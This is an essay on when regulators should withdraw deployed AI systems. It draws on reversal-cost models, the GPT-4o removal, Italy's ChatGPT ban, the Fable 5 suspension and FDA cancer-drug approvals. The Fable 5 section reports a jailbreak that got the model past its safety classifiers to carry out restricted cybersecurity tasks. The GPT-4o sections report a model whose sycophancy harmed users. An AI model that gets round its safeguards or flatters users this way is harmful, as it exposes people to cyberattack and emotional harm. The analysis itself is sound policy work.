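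This argument for waiting only works if somebody is collecting the evidence and prepared to act on it. A hospital that keeps no record of a triage tool's mistakes learns little from another month of using it. The argument is also weaker where a reviewer can suspend a system and bring it back later, since suspension doesn't rule out further tests. And adding up everyone's welfare doesn't show that the patients who bear the risk during that month may not be the ones who benefit from what the hospital learns.

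### Leniency as an encouragement to firms

Both models also give a reason to be more lenient than a reviewer would otherwise choose to be. A firm that expects to pay for a withdrawal may decide not to offer its product at all, and society loses if the product would probably have done good, most of it for people other than the firm. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a regulator may then do better by promising never to review the product after release, or by promising to apply a lenient standard. The second promise is hard to make credible, because outsiders can see whether a regulator reversed an approval but not what standard it applied. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that compensating the firm would be better still, because the regulator could then withdraw harmful products without discouraging useful ones.

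Henry and colleagues reach a similar result about testing. Firms pay for tests, so if most of a product's benefits go to others, firms will give up on promising products too soon. Lenient standards encourage them to continue. When the benefits to others are small, firms have too much reason to keep pursuing a doubtful product, and a regulator with no other tool should set standards stricter than the evidence alone would suggest. If courts can make firms pay for harm, liability discourages those firms instead, and the regulator can return to the ordinary standards.

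The case for extra leniency therefore depends on how much of a system's benefit its developer isn't paid for. A tool that stops infections from spreading beyond a hospital might qualify, but a chatbot whose developer already charges for most of its benefits probably would not.

A firm that felt sure of a lenient review would also have less reason to behave well beforehand. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the prospect of a later review can make firms behave better because they want to avoid reversal. They suggest that Facebook's limits on forwarding messages in WhatsApp, which reduced misinformation, may have been an attempt to earn policymakers' goodwill.

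### The value of an earlier screen

Many deployed systems have already passed a review before release, so a complaint about one of them is less likely to mean that the system is bad than the same complaint about a proposed system. Take the earlier example of 120 proposed systems, 25 of them bad, where a pre-release review stops 20 of the bad ones. The share of bad systems falls from 21 percent to 5 percent. Suppose a complaint arises with 80 percent of bad systems and 10 percent of sound ones. Among the original 120, it would arise with 20 bad systems and about 10 sound ones, so a system that attracted it would probably be bad. Among the 100 that passed, it would arise with 4 bad systems and about 10 sound ones, so a system that attracted it would be sound about seven times in ten.

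This defence is only as good as the earlier review. It does not apply where nobody carried one out, as with Indian building projects that received environmental clearance only after work had begun. It is also weak for problems the review never looked for. Bad systems that pass review mostly have faults that the tests miss, such as the sycophancy of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that earlier that month OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing.

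### Raising the reversal cost on purpose

The rule for withdrawal treats k as fixed, but a firm may be able to raise it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm that chooses k after receiving permission will choose a higher k than is best for society.

The reason is that the firm and the regulator disagree about cases near the cutoff. When θ is exactly −k/n, the regulator does not mind whether the activity continues or stops, but the firm would much rather continue. Raising k a little moves the cutoff, so the regulator lets the activity continue in some of those cases. Society gains nothing from this and bears a higher cost whenever reversal is still necessary. The firm won't raise k without limit, because in the model it has to pay that cost if the regulator stops the activity anyway.

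In the worked example, suppose a developer raised k from 10 to 21 and θ turned out to be −4. A regulator reasoning correctly would leave the system in use, because the remaining harm would be 20 units and withdrawal would lose 21. Society would end up with −24, instead of the −14 it would have had with k at 10. Each such decision is right when the regulator makes it, but firms that expect regulators to decide this way have a reason to entrench their systems before review.

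Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp shows how this might happen. When the European Commission approved the deal in 2014, it thought the two services would be technically difficult to combine, partly because it believed their customer identifiers were too hard to match. That belief proved false, and the Commission fined Facebook for giving it inaccurate information. Ottaviani and Wickelgren cite the simultaneous outage of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in October 2021 as a sign that the company had begun to combine them. By then the US Federal Trade Commission, which had also cleared the purchase, was suing Facebook over its acquisitions. The case does not prove a motive, since a company might integrate its services simply to run them more cheaply.

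An AI developer could do something similar by building a model into many of its products, or by making it hard for customers to move their work to a rival. It might have ordinary commercial reasons for doing so, and a reviewer would struggle to tell whether those were its real reasons.

A regulator could remove the temptation by committing in advance to reverse any activity whose reversal cost the firm had inflated. Ottaviani and Wickelgren doubt that this would work, because the regulator may not be able to specify the right level of the reversal cost, k, beforehand. That is another reason to be strict before release, when there is nothing to undo. Reversal may also cost less than firms suggest. Ottaviani and Wickelgren mention a 2021 survey by Kwoka and Valletti of past corporate break-ups that eventually led to lower prices and more innovation.

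### The removal and return of GPT-4o

Nobody has measured k for a major AI system, but OpenAI's first attempt to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT gives some idea of what it includes. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users lost access to GPT-4o immediately. Many protested, and that Sunday the chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would return, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within about a week of the launch, VentureBeat reported that GPT-4o was again a default option for all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

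OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did.

OpenAI had presented the original change as an upgrade, so the decision to restore GPT-4o was not clearly a judgment about safety. But the company knew about the risks while the model was still available. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, Altman said in October 2025 that GPT-4o was harming some users, and promised to keep it for paying adults for the time being. People briefed on the 2026 decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI was retiring the model partly because it had found its potential for harm hard to contain. By then a judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits involving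 ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

Whether OpenAI should have kept the model for those six months depends on how much good and harm it was doing, which outsiders cannot calculate. The episode does show a weakness in the −k/n rule, which assumes that keeping a system avoids the reversal cost altogether, whereas OpenAI only postponed it. If a system will be retired soon anyway, a reviewer should count only the difference between the reversal cost now and the reversal cost later. In the worked example, if k were 10 now and 6 at the end of the system's life, that difference would be 4 and the cutoff would rise from −2 to −0.8, so the reviewer should withdraw the system with θ = −1 immediately.

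Delay is easier to defend if someone uses the time to make withdrawal less disruptive. OpenAI said it had done so by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and letting users adjust their warmth. It added that only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it from a menu for each new chat. The *Journal* noted that 0.1 percent could still amount to hundreds of thousands of people.

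Withdrawing a system can also become harder the longer it is in use. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, argues that as users grow attached to a model, developers find later safety changes harder to make and may keep old models longer than they should. The evidence is thin, since Naito studied only 150 posts from the first two days of the protest over GPT-4o. Of these, 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones expressed attachment, which suggests that the same model may be harder to withdraw in some countries than in others.

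### What users lose

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the August protest. About 13 percent described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27 percent described an emotional bond with it. One person who used it in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they show what kinds of loss people felt but not how common those losses were among ChatGPT's users.

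Some of the anger was about how the model was removed. In many posts, users objected to losing the choice of model, and Lai concludes that this helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. If so, part of k was avoidable, and a developer could reduce it by giving notice and letting the old and new models overlap. Providing a newer model does not eliminate k by itself. Wu studied 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people judged a replacement partly by whether it could continue what they had built with the old model.

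Emotional attachment is hard to place in the model because the same quality in a system can cause both the harm of keeping it and the harm of withdrawing it. One user told the *Journal* that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. Lawyers for families suing OpenAI blame the harm on its tendency to affirm whatever users felt. A reviewer should count users' grief at losing a companion. But if the attachment harms some users, that harm continues for as long as they have access, while at least some of the grief should fade.

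Withdrawing a model can also break products that businesses have built on it. Patel (2026), a customer of Microsoft's cloud service, asked on a support forum when a smaller relative of GPT-4o would stop working there, because he had to replace it before his live product failed. OpenAI reduced such disruption by withdrawing its models only partially. It told software developers in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that they could still reach the retired models through its API, the interface that connects a model to other programs. It also offers organisations temporary access to some older models while they adapt, as described in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These measures make withdrawal less disruptive, but they also leave a possibly harmful model in use.

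Withdrawal can be incomplete even when the developer intends it to be complete. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that people were making substitutes before the model was withdrawn. A substitute spares its user some of the loss, but it may reproduce the original model's harm with nobody monitoring it.

### Evidence from a sudden ban

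Italy's data protection authority created a rare natural experiment on 1 April 2023 when it blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban was temporary, as was the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, so it is evidence only of the short-term harm from losing a system.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France after Italy blocked ChatGPT. Among Italian developers who belonged to an organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half for the first two working days after the block, then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no clear drop. Searches for tools for getting around the block rose, and the researchers think the time spent on this probably explains the lost work.

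Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), however, found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, while less experienced ones produced more and better work without ChatGPT. But it covered only a few days. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4 percent, and that beginners' productivity fell most.

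The disagreement matters less for k, the reversal cost, than it may seem. The work people lose each month without a useful system is already part of θ, which measures what the system contributes per period. A reviewer who also adds that loss to k counts it twice. Only one-off disruption, such as the two days Italian developers may have spent finding a way around the block, belongs in k. By that measure, k was small for this group.

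The disruption from a ban would probably be larger today. ChatGPT was less than five months old at the time of the ban, and few organisations had rebuilt their work around it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who gave up language models for four days, cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used them. Software developers may also have been unusually good at finding substitutes, whereas a benefits office that had dismissed its caseworkers could not replace them in two days.

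### Costs that outlast the system

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title phrase for the effects that are left in an organisation after it shuts a system down. Staff may have lost the skill to do the work themselves. The system's mistakes may remain in the organisation's records, and people may keep following routines designed around the system.

Only some of these effects favour keeping the system. Lost skill does, because the organisation must retrain or hire people if it withdraws the system, although waiting may make the shortage worse. Corrupted records are a reason to withdraw it sooner, since continued use adds errors. Harm that has already happened favours neither choice, because victims will need help whatever the reviewer decides.

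The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is mostly an example of past harm. From 2013 to 2019, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud. Frimpong reports that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families and that many fell into debt. Government reports in 2021 showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Withdrawing the system did not repair the damage, but neither would keeping it. Frimpong's other example, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because it was biased against women, provides no direct evidence of lasting effects. Amazon published no account of its hiring afterwards, and Frimpong acknowledges that any continuing influence is an inference.

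Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model assumes that stopping an activity ends its effects, and lasting damage weakens that assumption. If an office's staff keep using a biased algorithm's categories after the algorithm is withdrawn, withdrawal prevents only part of the future harm and is worth less than the model implies. The office may need to correct its records and retrain its staff to get the full benefit of withdrawal.

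### Whose costs should count

Some of k falls on users and some on the developer. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users lost working methods and, in some cases, a companion, while OpenAI lost customers. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes OpenAI restoring the model while people were cancelling their subscriptions. If a customer moves to a rival, the rival gains much of the revenue OpenAI loses. A developer will count that whole loss, but a regulator concerned with society should count much less of it.

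How the reversal cost is split between the developer and users can change the decision. Suppose that 7 of the 10 units in the worked example fall on the developer and 3 on users. A regulator who counts everyone's costs has a cutoff of −2 and keeps the system with θ = −1. A regulator who counts only the users' costs has a cutoff of −0.6 and withdraws it, assuming that θ also leaves out the developer's profit. Both regulators have the same evidence about the system, so a critic who calls the first one biased may really be objecting to its concern for the developer.

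Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the firm's welfare full weight, but they note that competition regulators in most countries give it none. If the firm alone would pay for reversal, such a regulator's cutoff moves to zero, meaning it stops anything that does net harm to the public, and the firm gains nothing by raising its own costs. But if other people would pay part of the cost, the firm has a reason to raise their share. For an AI developer, that would mean making users more dependent on its system, which successful products also tend to do.

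## The view that reviews after an alarm reject too readily

Many post-deployment reviews begin because something has gone wrong. A reviewer who has just read about a death or a security failure may not be lenient. On this view, such a reviewer overestimates a system's danger, gives too little weight to what people would lose without it, and withdraws systems worth keeping. Two well-known errors of judgement could cause this, and so could a regulator's duty to protect consumers, even if the regulator makes no error.

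### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested it with the story of a city deciding whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who made the decision before any flood, 24 percent thought the risk was high enough to justify the expense. Others had the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of these, 57 percent thought the flood had been likely enough to make the city negligent. Warning a third group about hindsight made no significant difference.

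Outcome bias is the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when the risk is known and fixed. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision more highly when the patient lived than when he died. When asked, students generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

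Suppose a hospital's triage tool misses a patient who then dies. Hindsight bias would make the reviewer think the hospital should have seen the failure coming. Outcome bias would make the approval look like a poor decision even if the reviewer accepted that the risk had been small and worth taking. No one in either experiment was asked whether to withdraw something, and a post-deployment review is supposed to be about future use. But a reviewer who has decided the approval was reckless will probably find it hard to approve the tool again.

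An accident is also evidence that a system is faulty, so some extra worry is justified. Suppose a reviewer thinks a system has a 90 percent chance of being sound, with a 2 percent yearly risk of a serious accident, and a 10 percent chance of being faulty, with a 20 percent yearly risk. The overall risk is 3.8 percent a year. If an accident happens in the first year, the probability that the system is faulty rises to about 53 percent and the risk for the following year to about 11.5 percent, so the reviewer should triple the estimate. Raising it to 30 percent would be an overreaction, because even a system known to be faulty has a yearly risk of only 20 percent.

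Even reviewers without outcome bias may have to answer to people who have it. The public may blame reviewers for a death even if keeping the system was sensible, but will rarely blame them for the benefits lost by withdrawing it. This pushes reviewers toward withdrawal. Reviewers who approved the system earlier also want to defend that decision, which pushes them toward keeping it, and it is not obvious which pressure is stronger.

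### A regulator that ignores profits

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, show how a regulator could be too cautious without any psychological bias. In their model, a regulator can't examine a product until it is on the market. The product earns its firm a profit of π, gives consumers a benefit of V and does harm of h. Society is better off with the product if h is less than V + π. But the regulator ignores the firm's profit, so it wants to ban the product whenever h is greater than V.

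Suppose V is 6 and the profit, π, is 4. A product that does 8 units of harm leaves society 2 units better off, but a regulator that ignores the profit sees a loss of 2 and bans it. If the harm were below 6 or above 10, the regulator would make the same decision even if it counted the profit.

A fine can correct this. If the regulator proves that the harm is 8 and makes the firm pay consumers at least 2, consumers no longer lose and the regulator lets the product stay. But the regulator usually can't impose a fine without proof, so if its investigation is inconclusive and the expected harm is 8, it will try to ban the product. Sometimes it will even try to ban it before investigating, which in this model is never best for society. To get the right decisions from such a regulator, the law would have to forbid bans without proof when the expected harm is between 6 and 10, and allow them when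 it is higher.

The result depends on assuming that the regulator gives profits no weight. A regulator that counted them in full would draw the line at 10. One that ignored them would draw it at 6 even before release, so acting only after release is not what makes the regulator too cautious. Whether 6 is too cautious is partly a moral question. Someone who thinks a safety agency should not trade consumers' health for a firm's profit would say 6 is the right line.

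The model also leaves out reversal cost, but the consumer regulator it describes would still count any disruption to consumers. The model therefore supports only the narrower claim that such a regulator will undervalue losses to firms.

Some excess caution might be useful, because the threat of a ban gives firms a reason to look for harms themselves. Figueroa and colleagues prove that if the rules lead the regulator to decide correctly, the firm does no research into its product's harms. They look for the best compromise in numerical examples where consumers and the firm each gain 1 unit from the product. When the expected harm is 1.49 or less, the best rules forbid bans without proof, and the firm does no research. When it is 1.65, the best rules allow such bans, although the product's expected benefit still exceeds its harm, and the threat leads the firm to spend 38 percent of its resources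 researching how harmful the product is.

The model mainly concerns products that firms can't easily change once someone discovers the harm, such as asbestos. A developer can often change an AI system's safeguards within days, so an alarmed reviewer may be able to demand a repair instead of a ban. The US government did both in June 2026.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

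The US government had known about the release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none of them found a way to defeat the safeguards broadly. A source close to the company said that the government did not object to the release, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved it.

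The alarm came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Its researchers found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that got Fable 5 to carry out some cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly and the matter reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

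According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

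The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but in practice it led to their withdrawal. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said this was deliberate. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the models would have to go offline, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the same official, they hoped to show that the company had already solved the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic had to make more. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to what he called "certain trusted partners", more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos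 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Fable 5 stayed offline.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

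### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

The government objected mainly to how Anthropic had responded to the warning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a credible partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that, on this account, the order was a reluctant last resort. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

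Another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. This complaint seems partly based on hindsight. Anthropic had said at launch that no safeguards were likely to be perfect, and the government, which had worked with Anthropic to test them, could have objected then. A complaint about what Anthropic did after learning of an actual jailbreak would be fairer.

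Officials also had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently from its rivals. One told Axios that they did not see other models as national security threats because none was as capable as Mythos. A flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model behind them is more dangerous. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos. If that report was true, it would justify much of the alarm.

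Anthropic's own tests, however, suggest that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic found that many less capable models, including older ones of its own and some from other developers, could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

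Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, said the government's response was far out of proportion. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter making a similar argument. But the tests covered only what Amazon had obtained from the model, so they could not rule out that someone else using the same method would have obtained something worse. Anthropic says the method was narrow, and the government has not published evidence to the contrary.

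To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* suggests that this will make Fable 5 even harder to use for defending computer systems, work for which some professionals had already found it too restrictive. If Amazon's method gave attackers nothing new, the extra blocking does mostly harm, and the overreaction has continued after Fable 5's return.

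Anthropic adds that CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of CAISI's opinion, given without test results. If it is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had caused the emergency. That does not quite contradict the official who said CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that testers want closed.

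### Was the government too strict or too lenient?

One reading is that the government rejected the model too readily. It withdrew the model over abilities available elsewhere, then let it return with a narrow fix. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that if advanced cyber abilities justified the order, other developers should have received similar letters. The order also harmed others besides Anthropic. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems.

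However, condemning the order merely because the jailbreak now looks minor would be outcome bias. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument later. Suppose officials saw a 10 percent chance that the jailbreak exposed the model's most dangerous abilities. If it did, it would do 100 units of harm over three weeks, while suspending the model for those weeks would do 5 units. The expected harm from waiting is 10 units, so they should suspend the model, even though the suspension will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten.

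The suspension also caused fairly little disruption, at least for Fable 5. The public had been using the model for only three days, so few people could have come to depend on it as others had on GPT-4o.

It is fairer to judge officials by what they could have found out on 12 June. Anthropic told them that day that other models could produce the same results, and checking this should not have taken weeks. If a day of testing had cut the chance of serious danger from 10 percent to 1 percent, the expected harm would have fallen to about 1 unit, and keeping the model offline for the rest of the three weeks would no longer have been worth it. On these numbers, keeping the model offline on the first night is easier to defend than keeping it offline in the third week.

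The opposite reading is that the government approved the models too soon because of the growing harm from keeping them offline. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, told Axios that the order had undermined the government's own programme for selling American AI abroad (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

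The government also seems to have lowered its demands. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials at first wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but settled for a classifier aimed mainly at one method and promises about the future. Many experts think safeguards nobody can bypass are impossible with present techniques, so officials would have been right to drop that demand even if the suspension had done no harm. The change is therefore not clear evidence that officials became more lenient as the harm grew.

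Other parts of the episode suggest that the approval was not hurried. Reviewers looking for an excuse to approve would probably have accepted Anthropic's first changes. The models also came back in a sensible order, with trusted organisations regaining access before the general public.

The costs may have had more influence on Anthropic than on the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that open conflict with the administration could have interfered with the sale. Anthropic later warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A company in that position might accept a classifier it considered unnecessary, and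 the safety review would then look successful even if there had been little danger.

The jailbreak may also not have been the main reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials acted partly on a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this in talks about the order. The *Washington Post* reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. The more these other factors influenced the order, the weaker the case is as evidence of how reviewers respond to an alarm.

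### What would separate the two readings

A quick return after a modest repair fits both readings, so the timing alone isn't enough to choose between them. Better evidence would be the government's test results, its records of why it lifted the order, and its treatment of a comparable model that nobody yet depended on.

| Evidence | If the order was an overreaction | If costs forced the approval |
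|---|---|---|
| Tests of Fable 5 as first released | About as risky as models left in use | Much riskier than models left in use |
| Tests with the new classifier | Risk was low before and after | Risk still above the level officials had thought acceptable |
| Records of the decision to lift the order | Officials relied on test results | Officials relied on the cost to industry or allies |
| An equally capable model with the same flaw, not yet released | Officials approve it about as quickly | Officials hold it back for longer |

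OpenAI's GPT-5.6 comes closest to the comparison in the last row. While Fable 5 was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. OpenAI did so and planned a wider release within weeks. But GPT-5.6 was a different model, its maker was not in a dispute with the Pentagon, and nobody had reported the same flaw in it. Its slower release could reflect any of these differences, or the government's new caution after the Fable 5 order.

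Both readings could be partly right. Officials might have been too strict on 12 June, when they knew little, and then approved the models on 30 June for commercial reasons rather than because of the tests. The approval could still have been correct.

Even complete records would show only whether this order was reasonable, not whether reviewers generally overreact to alarms. If officials suspend a model whenever they see a 10 percent chance of serious danger, and their estimates are accurate, nine suspensions in ten will turn out to be false alarms. Any one suspension will therefore usually be a false alarm, even when officials judge well. Showing that they overreact would require many alarms in which serious danger turned out to be much rarer than they had estimated.

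To count those cases, officials would have to record their estimates before they know the answer and say what level of danger justifies a suspension. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models in early August but did not publish it. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started work on a shared scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which could at least make alarms easier to compare.

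## What happened when other regulators reviewed things already in use

One suspended model is too little evidence of how reviewers usually behave, but other regulators have faced similar decisions for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies sell some drugs before anyone knows whether they help patients, and must then decide what to do if no benefit is found in a later trial. In India, officials and judges have had to decide what to do about mines, factories and hospitals that developers built without environmental permission.

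### Cancer drugs sold before proof of benefit

The FDA began its accelerated approval programme in 1992, for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug affects a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It does not have to show first that patients live longer or feel better. The company must then run a confirmatory trial while the drug is on sale. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it fails, the company can withdraw the approval or the FDA can revoke it. Each approval covers one use of the drug, called an indication, so a drug can lose one indication and stay on sale for others.

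*Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials* (Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim, 2021) identified 18 cancer indications, involving ten drugs, that had failed this later stage. In 16 cases the drug did not lengthen survival in the required trial, and in the other two the company never completed the trial. By July 2021, manufacturers had withdrawn 11 of the 18 indications and the FDA had revoked one, the use of bevacizumab for breast cancer. The other six were still on the drugs' labels.

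Not all of those six are mistakes. The FDA had converted two of them to regular approval. One was nivolumab for melanoma, where other trials of the same drug had succeeded. The other was bevacizumab for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Its approval is more likely to have been a mistake, because the drug delayed tumour growth but did not improve survival or quality of life. The other four were awaiting a decision.

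A larger study followed 129 drug-indication pairs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 46 had more than five years of follow-up. The researchers counted a benefit only if patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. The table, based on figures in OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer*, shows what happened to the 46.

| Outcome | Benefit shown | No benefit shown | Total |
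|---|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 20 | 9 | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 0 | 10 | 10 (22%) |
| Still waiting for a result | 0 | 7 | 7 (15%) |
| Total | 20 (43%) | 26 (57%) | 46 |

Of the 19 indications that had shown no benefit and received a final decision, the FDA made nine permanent, and the other ten left the market. Making nine permanent looks lenient, although in some of those nine the drug may have slowed the cancer's growth, which many patients would value even without proof of a longer life. The researchers also relied on published results, which may have been incomplete.

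A mistaken conversion is also hard to undo. Edward Cliff, one of the researchers, says in the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that the FDA gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, making it harder to withdraw the drug or to make the company finish any further trials.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, by Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, gives more recent figures over a longer period. It covers 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions, 34 showed longer survival. Of the 98 trials that could be scored on a European scale of clinical benefit, 23 rated low.

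### How long withdrawal took

Gyawali and colleagues found that the median time from the announcement of a failed trial to the withdrawal of the indication was 1.6 years, and the longest was 3.75 years. They left out gefitinib, a lung cancer drug, because the FDA restricted access to it within six months but the manufacturer took another eight years to formally withdraw the indication.

Olaratumab for soft tissue sarcoma was withdrawn fastest, in three months. In its confirmatory trial, patients who received the drug lived no longer than those who didn't, and their cancer progressed sooner. The drug had no other approved use, so withdrawal took it off the market, and its manufacturer had more to lose than most. The case fits the finding from the escalation experiments that people persist less when a failure is unmistakable.

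Withdrawals seem to have become faster. The AACR article reports that, among indications approved from 2013 to 2017, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of that fall was inevitable, because an indication approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years when the study came out in 2024. Any slow withdrawals of indications approved in the later years had not happened yet. The trend is also based on only ten withdrawals.

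Evidence can take longer to arrive than the decision that follows it. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* describes a separate study of four withdrawn indications. The first bad results took 12 to 113 months to become public, and withdrawal took another 1 to 47 months.

Less useful drugs also seem to spend longer on sale before their benefit is proven. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a high benefit in their confirmatory trials took a median of 2.3 years to gain regular approval, while other drugs took 3.9 years. Companies may hurry trials they expect to succeed, or the gap may arise simply because a small benefit takes longer to detect than a large one.

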